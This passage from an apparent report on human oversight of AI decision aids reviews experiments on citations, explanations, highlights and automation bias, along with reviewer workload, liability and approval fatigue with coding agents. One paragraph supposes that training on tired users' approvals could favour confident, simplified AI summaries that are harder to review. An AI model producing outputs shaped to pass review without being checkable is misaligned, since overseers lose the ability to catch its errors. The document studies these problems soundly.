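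*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which one language model writes an answer and another then searches for citations that support it. A reviewer can use such a citation to check a claim, but it does not show what the answer was based on. The search is also unlikely to find documents that contradict the answer.

Explanations can mislead in a similar way. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many took its written reasons as a roughly accurate account of how it had reached the answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this, and research that the paper cites supports them. The reasons are arguments for the answer, and often do not match the process that produced it. In the payslip example, the applicant's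 stable hours may not have influenced the recommendation.

### Whether explanations expose mistakes

Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations on 457 American hospital clinicians in a randomised study (*JAMA*, 2023). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the likely cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when an image also marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

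The researchers had deliberately biased some of the other predictions, for instance by giving patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without image explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The images may have helped a little, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

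Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review in *AI & Society* of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Explanations could make people more willing to accept a system, but often did not improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Spending more effort on verification made people less complacent about bad recommendations. The review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations, so it covers only part of the evidence.

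Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

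| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

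Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were better at this than those who saw the ranked list, which may have seemed so complete that radiologists stopped considering other diagnoses. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a short answer. They did better overall than the short-answer group partly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses and partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

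The paper's attempts to separate these effects gave mixed results. Reasoning still did better than the short answer in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant benefit in cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, though few cases met that condition.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, explanations helped people benefit from good advice but gave them little or no protection against bad advice. Explanations like these can improve decisions a great deal when the machine is usually right, but the results do not show that a reviewer with an explanation will catch the machine's mistakes.

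An explanation can expose a mistake if it contains something the reader can check. In the maze experiments, participants could see a highlighted path run through a wall. Kim and colleagues found a textual equivalent in their second study, a controlled experiment where three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

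### Three checks

To approve the refusal properly, the caseworker has to answer three questions:

1. Does the source contain the claim?
2. Is the claim a correct reading of the source?
3. Does the decision follow from all the evidence?

In the payslip example, the figure of $4,350 is in the source, but it is not a month's pay. The refusal could be wrong even if the highlighted line were accurate and the decision aid had read it correctly. For example, the payslip might show $4,350 in pay for March, but the applicant might have lost her job since then and sent in her employer's letter.

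| Check | What the caseworker does with a link | What changes if the line is on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Is $4,350 on the payslip? | Opens the payslip and looks for the figure | A glance is enough |
| Is it a month's pay? | Finds the label and works out what it means | The label is visible, but the caseworker still has to understand it |
| Should the office refuse the benefit? | Reads the rest of the file and applies the rules | Nothing |

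Payslips are easy to read, so this example makes the second check look easier than it often is. The online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures for Beck and colleagues could see the source table, but still missed most of the errors that they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules.

The third check can take far longer than the other two. Suppose 50 of the office's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. In 20 of them the figure is not in the document, in 15 the machine has misread it, and in 15 something elsewhere in the file should have changed the decision. Finding a figure through a link takes two minutes, or 33 hours for all 1,000 cases. Showing the line on the screen cuts this to five seconds, or about 1.4 hours in all. The caseworkers could then catch the 20 missing figures and perhaps many of the misreadings. To find the last 15 errors, they would still have to read all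 1,000 files, which would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

These numbers are invented, but they show why an office should find out what kinds of mistakes its decision aid makes before it pays for a feature that shows sources. If the aid copies figures accurately but often overlooks relevant documents, highlighting its sources will reveal few of its errors.

Provenance also cannot show what the machine left out. If the decision aid ignored the employer's letter, no highlight will point to it. Web search has the same problem, because the pages a system visits are not always the ones it cites. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands appear in AI search, warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved. Even a correctly cited passage can be false, or misleading without its context, as *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations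 via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) points out.

### Answers with and without sources

In a controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 American adults answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real, relevant web pages that were generally accurate.

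| Participants agreed with Theta when it was | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |

Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree less with wrong answers and more with right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

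The rates of agreement with wrong answers are high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants would have given the wrong answer without Theta, so the comparison between columns is more informative than the rates themselves.

Whether sources alone are the best choice depends on how often the system is right. Based on the table, participants would give more correct answers with both sources and an explanation than with sources alone if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time. An institution whose machine is right 95% of the time might therefore show both, but its reviewers would catch fewer of the machine's errors.

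Citations can also reassure people without informing them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put their own questions to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions.

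The paper reports that participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants who looked at a random citation trusted the answer about as much as an answer without citations (7.55 out of 10, against 7.73). A citation can therefore raise trust in a claim it does not support, at least until someone looks at the citation.

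### How often people open sources

Most people do not open the sources they are shown. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI-generated summary above the search results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

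That figure says little about professional reviewers, because many searches are for trivial facts that nobody needs to verify. The rates are higher in experiments where people have more reason to check:

| Setting | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches | Clicking a source in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| People asking a chatbot their own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
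| Students judging whether chatbots' answers were accurate | Clicking a reference | About 12% for the most-used references |
| People answering Kim's difficult questions | Clicking at least one link | 25.8% of answers with links |
| People answering questions while thinking aloud | Clicking a link | 63.8% |

The second row comes from the experiment by Ding and colleagues, where hovering over a citation showed only its web address, so some of the people counted as checking may never have read the source. The third row comes from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), in which Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Although this was their whole task, the students seldom opened a reference, and they were generally satisfied with the answers.

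The last two rows come from Kim and colleagues. Thinking aloud may have encouraged people to check, so the 63.8% probably overstates what they would do alone. In the controlled experiment, the average was 25.8%, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source and 45 did so for every answer that had one. An institution with reviewers like these would have to look at them individually, because the average would not show that most were approving outputs without opening the evidence.

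When Theta was wrong, participants often answered incorrectly even after opening a source. Those who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, although the linked pages were generally accurate. Some may not have found the relevant passage, and others may have misunderstood it. Participants who had links but did not open them were right 24.2% of the time. The links do not necessarily explain the whole difference, because the people who clicked may already have been more careful or more doubtful. Answers where participants opened a link also took about a minute longer on average.

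Designers can get around the low click rate by displaying sources without requiring a click. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) compared four designs in an experiment with 372 people who used a chatbot to write short essays on policy. Two designs always showed the details of each source, either at the end of the answer or in a sidebar level with the sentence that cited it. The other two hid the details until the user opened a collapsible list or moved the mouse over the citation. As the number of citations grew, essays by people with the sidebar scored higher on critical thinking than those by the other groups. But software assigned the scores, and participants had to cite at least four sources to finish, so the experiment does not show that a sidebar would get a hurried reviewer to read the sources.

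The sidebar may also persuade people. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) describes an experiment with four citation designs and a version without sources. Only the sidebar increased participants' agreement with the claims they were reading about. This could be a benefit if the claims were true and the sources sound, but it is a reason for caution when a reviewer is looking for mistakes, because visible evidence can make a claim more convincing before the reviewer has examined it.

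### Highlights that made wrong answers more convincing

Nguyen and colleagues found the same danger with highlighting. Their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, has a language model repeat the user's question with the key facts marked, then mark the phrases in its reasoning that rely on those facts. Matching colours let the reader trace each step back to the question. The method made the models more accurate on most of the tasks in the paper.

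The researchers then tested whether the highlights helped people check the answers. They recruited 63 students, each of whom judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading problems, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the reasoning with highlights, and others saw the same reasoning without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
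| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students worked about a quarter faster with highlights but accepted many more wrong answers. The highlights mainly made them more willing to accept an answer, correct or not.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve people's accuracy in practice, because language models are right much more than half the time. Suppose a model is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. At the rates in the table, students with highlights would make 170 mistakes, rejecting 147 correct answers and accepting 23 wrong ones. Without highlights, they would make 215, rejecting 201 correct answers and accepting 14 wrong ones. Highlights would reduce the total, but a reviewer is there to catch the machine's errors, and nine more of those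 would get through.

Even the lower total is uncertain. With roughly 30 students in each group and large differences between students, the improvement on right answers could easily be due to chance, though the decline on wrong answers is less likely to be. If the improvement is not real, highlights only speed people up and make them worse at finding errors.

Unlike the marked line on the payslip, these highlights appear in a copy of the question that the language model produced, and the model also selected which facts to mark. Its mistakes were often in the reasoning or calculation that followed, and highlighting a correct fact does not expose them. The payslip display would have the same weakness if the system retyped the line as "Monthly pay: $4,350" and highlighted that, because the caseworker would be comparing the machine's mistake with a copy of the same mistake.

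### Information without a recommendation

A decision aid can also present the evidence without a recommendation. Sarter and Schroeder tested this with pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is may make the situation worse. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where ice was forming, nine had a command display, which gave instructions for responding to it, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches.

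Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no display, and the command display did more harm. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the decision aid is perfectly reliable. The groups were small, but the result makes sense. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to connect that information with how the aircraft is behaving, and may notice that they do not fit, whereas a pilot given an instruction can carry it out without thinking about the ice.

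Benk and Miller's more recent word-puzzle experiment included groups who received only a recommendation or only tools for exploring the evidence. Of two other groups given a recommendation, one also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and the other could also explore alternative interpretations. All three groups with a recommendation needed significantly less evidence than people without AI to accept that a theme was present. The shift on the criterion scale was largest for those who also saw an explanation (0.34), compared with 0.21 for those who could explore alternatives and 0.19 for those who received only a recommendation.

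The group with tools but no recommendation shifted by 0.09, which was not significantly different from having no AI. This suggests that once people have seen a recommendation, better tools may not restore their original standard of evidence. But the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 could be due to chance, and the paper reports no direct test of it. The evidence that explanations made the shift larger is stronger than the evidence that leaving out the recommendation prevented it.

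In the welfare office, the display could show the monthly pay, the year-to-date pay and the income limit, and leave the comparison to the caseworker. This would work only if the facts were right. If the screen wrongly showed "Monthly income: $4,350. Limit: $1,600", nearly every caseworker would refuse the benefit, even though the screen made no recommendation. Choosing which facts to show can also steer the decision, for example if the screen left out the employer's letter.

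Leaving out the recommendation also has drawbacks. Benk and Miller's participants took much longer without one and were no more accurate overall. Reviewers would also lose the benefit of the machine's answer in cases where the machine is far better than they are. The design makes most sense when the reviewer can decide well from the facts and a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

### Requirements for a display that reviewers can check

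Several design requirements follow from these experiments, although nobody has tested them all together.

1. The display should show the original passage beside the claim without requiring a click, since few people open links. It should include the label and the neighbouring lines. A cropped image of "$4,350" without the words "year to date" would seem to confirm the caseworker's mistake.
2. The passage should be an image or exact extract of the source that the software takes directly from the file. A language model should not retype it.
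3. Each fact on which the decision depends should have its own source, and the display should mark any that has none. For the refusal, those facts are the applicant's monthly pay and the income limit. Citations for the uncontested parts of the text would add reassurance but no useful evidence.
4. The display should list every document in the file and show which ones the system used. A caseworker who sees "employer's letter: not used" has a reason to open it. The list cannot help with documents that nobody added to the file.
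5. The evidence should come before the machine's reasoning, which should be short. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, because a satisfying explanation may reduce people's interest in the sources. Their experiment did not test that order.
6. The institution should test the display on the decision aid's real mistakes and count separately how many wrong outputs reviewers accept and how many right ones they reject. Speed, satisfaction and overall accuracy could all have made the highlighting experiment look like a success.

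Reviewers also need to know what happens after they correct an output, and changing the interface may not be enough for them to find out. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The researchers added filters for choosing which conversations to review and a way to share cases with colleagues. The tutors valued both but remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference. The university used their feedback to update the assistant only once during the study.

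## Workload, blame and review rules inside institutions

Reviewers who never learn what became of their corrections have little reason to keep making them. Institutions can discourage disagreement much more strongly by leaving reviewers no time to check, or by making it more work or more dangerous for them to refuse an output than to approve it. A better display does not solve these problems, because they also affect reviewers who can see the evidence clearly.

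### Time and volume

Institutions often buy decision aids to save time, but reviewers may need that time to check the output. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, gives asylum caseworkers one tool that summarises interview transcripts and another that answers questions about country policy. According to Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, both use GPT-4o, and the summary tool came into full use in April 2026. The immigration-law service EIN quotes the Home Office as saying that the technology could save "up to an hour per case" without compromising the quality of human decisions.

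A summary can leave out the sentence on which an asylum claim depends, and a caseworker can find the omission only by reading the transcript. Suppose reading a transcript takes 50 minutes, reading the summary takes ten, and the rest of the case takes 90. In a seven-hour day, a caseworker who reads transcripts can finish three cases, and one who reads only summaries can finish four. If managers raise the daily target to four, each case gets 105 minutes, which leaves five minutes for the transcript after the summary and the other work. The tool's effect on checking therefore depends on what managers do with the time it saves. According to Cigna's internal figures, its doctors had no time for checking.

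Volume can also wear down attention when each check is short. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, ask users for permission before taking certain actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. When Anthropic introduced an automatic permission mode for its agent Claude Code in 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. Careful users might approve just as many, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. But users who have found nothing wrong with many requests in a row have little reason to read the next one closely.

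Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users for fewer approvals. An organisation can specify what an agent may do alone, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and have the agent present a finished piece of work for review all at once. Reviewing related changes together makes it easier to see whether they fit, but a tired user can approve a large batch as carelessly as a single command, with more at stake.

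### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

The Home Office also uses IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), a tool that recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International used freedom of information requests to obtain training materials for the tool, which refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the residence scheme for EU citizens. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

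The effect of such a rule is easiest to see in a reviewer who has already checked a case and has doubts about it. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* is the reviewer's loss from letting an error through, and *r* is the time needed to write a justification, the reviewer gains by rejecting only if

p × L > r

With the 30-minute loss used earlier and a justification that takes ten minutes, the reviewer has to be more than one-third sure of an error before rejecting is worth the trouble. If accepting also required a ten-minute explanation, the two costs would cancel out. (The formula ignores what the reviewer loses by rejecting a correct recommendation.)

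The Home Office describes the process differently. It told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool". The absence of targets matters because targets were a large part of what went wrong in Robodebt. But one option still takes less effort than the other, and officials with a backlog have their own reasons to choose the quicker one. Privacy International quotes lawyers for people in immigration detention who say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

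None of this shows how often officials accept a bad recommendation, and there is a reasonable case for requiring them to give reasons for overrides. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, and having to write down a reason might have led them to drop their weakest overrides. When online workers had to correct the greenhouse gas figures they rejected, they also rejected fewer correct figures. Discouraging casual overrides makes sense if the machine is accurate and a wrong acceptance does little harm, but it makes much less sense for deportations. The Home Office could keep the requirement and also ask officials to explain a random sample of their acceptances, which would show whether they had reasons for accepting.

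Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and another immigration tool on 18 August 2025 (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the AI systems the Home Office was trialling or using.

### Arrests without independent evidence

Some procedures let a reviewer act on a machine's output without finding other evidence for it. In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. In March 2019, police ran a still from the shop's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was innocent. The report on the match stated that it was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives then showed Williams's photograph, along with five others,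 to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours.

The contractor's choice relied on the same video as the software's match, so it was not a second piece of evidence. Software that searches a huge collection of photographs for a face like the thief's will tend to find someone who looks like the thief, and a person comparing that photograph with the video will probably see the resemblance too. Evidence of where Williams was that day would have provided an independent check. The detectives had about ten months between the match and the arrest to look for it, so time pressure does not explain why they didn't. The warning on the report also contained the main lesson of a literacy course.

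Williams sued, and in a June 2024 settlement Detroit paid him $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people after such matches without independent evidence. Detroit's new rule requires no change to the software, but it makes independent evidence a condition of arrest, so a detective who skips the check should get no warrant.

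### The price of overruling a machine that was right

Reviewers may also fear the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with a machine. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who did so. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice suits. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The table combines figures from *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) and *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

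| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It had missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It had missed the bleed too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It had found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors ruled against the radiologist far more often when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed. In the suit over a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had overruled it. Hospitals could therefore give some protection to doctors who disagree with their AI by measuring how often it raises false alarms.

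These were individual answers to a short written case, given without lawyers or jury deliberation. Each case also began with a radiologist's mistake that had harmed someone, as real lawsuits do. Courts therefore don't hear about radiologists who rightly dismiss a false alarm and spare the patient an unnecessary scan. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries doctors will protect themselves by ordering more follow-up scans and examinations. A radiologist who orders a scan whenever the AI raises an alarm has stopped exercising judgement, even though the patient's record will show many follow-up steps.

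The order of work also affects blame. In a later experiment by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people judged the brain-bleed case. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Judging first may therefore have a legal benefit even where it does not improve accuracy. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the benefit comes from the procedure, and a hospital could get it even if the first reading were as perfunctory as the approval it replaced.

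People other than jurors also judge doctors more favorably for following an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American and German adults. It also surveyed German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide malpractice cases. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended one of the two doses. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

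| Who judged, and the dose the doctor gave | AI recommended that dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |

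Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that rejecting advice to give standard care looked less reasonable than accepting it, while accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice looked about equally reasonable. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual treatment, so that comparison mixes the effect of rejecting advice with the effect of the treatment. Each row of the table holds the treatment constant. In all six rows, the doctor looked more reasonable if the AI had recommended the dose, and in four of them the difference was statistically significant. The differences are modest, and the survey dates from 2023 and 2024. Still, the physicians, who could best judge the dose themselves, rated a doctor who chose the nonstandard dose as more reasonable when an AI had recommended it.

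### Who absorbs the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who are blamed for a machine's failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

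One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Kahn and colleagues describe how ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane and, amid many alerts, did not recognise the stall. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the design, which left them to handle a confusing emergency with almost no warning. Physicians may come to be blamed in the same way. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator.

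Elish's term does not fit every reviewer who gets blamed. A radiologist with the scan on the screen and enough time to study it has real control over the result. The imagined caseworker with five minutes for a 50-minute transcript has very little. Blaming that caseworker for a missed sentence would leave the next caseworker with the same daily target.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A shield would make it safer for clinicians to disagree with an AI, but a broad one would also make it safer to approve its output without checking it, because it would reduce *L* in the checking formula, the loss that gives the reviewer a reason to check. A narrower law could protect doctors who examined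 the case and recorded why they disagreed, but not those who approved the output without reading it.

Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are accountable for. In another flight-simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making students answer for narrower things, such as how fast they responded, did not have the same benefit. An insurer that ranks its doctors by cases cleared is likewise holding them accountable for speed.

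Telling people that they are accountable may also have less effect on professionals. In the experiment with the false fire message, telling pilots this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Two missile systems and two doctrines

Training and standing orders, like targets and blame, can shape how people in an institution use a machine. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can leave identification to the operator, identify a target and wait for the operator to fire, or fire unless the operator stops them.

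The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves so little time for a decision. Critics found that the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode. It misidentified the target, and an operator who had been trained to react quickly and trust the system confirmed the engagement.

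The Navy favored the crew's judgment over automation. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. Three years earlier, in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people, although Aegis had worked correctly. Aegis showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending.

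Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisational policy can build in a bias towards the machine or towards the human, and that either bias can end in disaster. The evidence that policy creates such a bias is stronger for Patriot than for Aegis. The Navy's manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. It also told sailors who were short of time to assume that a contact without the correct friend-or-foe response was an enemy, which does not encourage reflection. A handful of incidents in different wars cannot show which doctrine kills fewer people, but they do show that two organisations can give operators the same controls and very different reasons to use them.

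### Skills that fade with use of the machine

Even with enough time and no fear of blame, a reviewer needs to know the work, and long spells of reviewing may erode that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. The user has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee what might go wrong, usually faster than anyone can read the agent's output. Users respond by skimming. They also get less practice at the underlying work because they do less of it, and newcomers may never learn it. When the agent makes a rare and serious mistake, the person who has to step in is out of practice and has lost track of what the agent was doing.

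Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that is particular to AI. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simplified summaries, which are even harder to review properly. They do not show that this has happened.

The evidence for lasting skill loss among reviewers is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers can take these shortcuts without having forgotten how to read code. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with help differs from overseeing a system for years.

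More direct evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which followed four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have caused the drop, but a drop of that size would matter to patients whenever the software was unavailable or wrong.

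Most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose concern staffing. Reviewers would regularly do the work without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks, and take enforced breaks. Nobody would approve outputs they personally benefit from, and managers would drop targets that reward volume. The institution would also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work to satisfy it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software records time per case can leave the file open without reading it.

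Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This difference makes the earlier experience a poor guide, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. This reply is stronger, since the experiments with explanations and highlights measured people who had been working for minutes rather than months.

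A third objection is that well-aligned AI will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on the approval of inattentive users would not produce one.

### Making the institution prove that review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggested to him that people cannot do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

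Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine and reject the justification through a democratic process. Under this proposal, the Home Office would have to show that officials reject IPIC's wrong recommendations while working with their usual backlog, under the rule that asks them to explain rejections but not acceptances. Having an official consider each recommendation would not be enough.

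The proposal's great merit is that it would require institutions to measure whether their reviewers catch errors, which most of the institutions in this section did not do. A welfare office that had to prove its review worked would also have an incentive to set workloads that let reviewers catch errors.

It would be expensive, however, especially for careful agencies with accurate machines. If a decision aid is wrong in 1% of cases, an office has to establish the right answer in about 5,000 cases to collect 50 real errors, barely enough to estimate roughly how many its reviewers catch. A small council could not afford this for every tool it buys. An agency that wants the system also has an incentive to design an easy test, with obvious errors and well-rested staff, and members of the public who examine the results may not notice.

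If an algorithm would reduce wrongful refusals, delaying it also does harm, because more people are wrongly refused while the agency gathers its evidence. Caseworkers who decide alone make mistakes too, and nobody requires an agency to prove beforehand that their unaided decisions are good. Green's proposal is easier to defend if it compares the system with the agency's existing decisions, so that a system with imperfect review can still pass if it does better than the staff do now.

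A trial before adoption also tests reviewers at their best. They are new to the system, know they are being watched, and have not yet seen a long run of correct outputs. The attentional model predicts that they will check less over time, and the Polish figures suggest that they may also become less able to check. An agency would have to repeat the test after a year of ordinary work and be willing to withdraw the system even though its staff would by then depend on it.

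## What the law counts as human review

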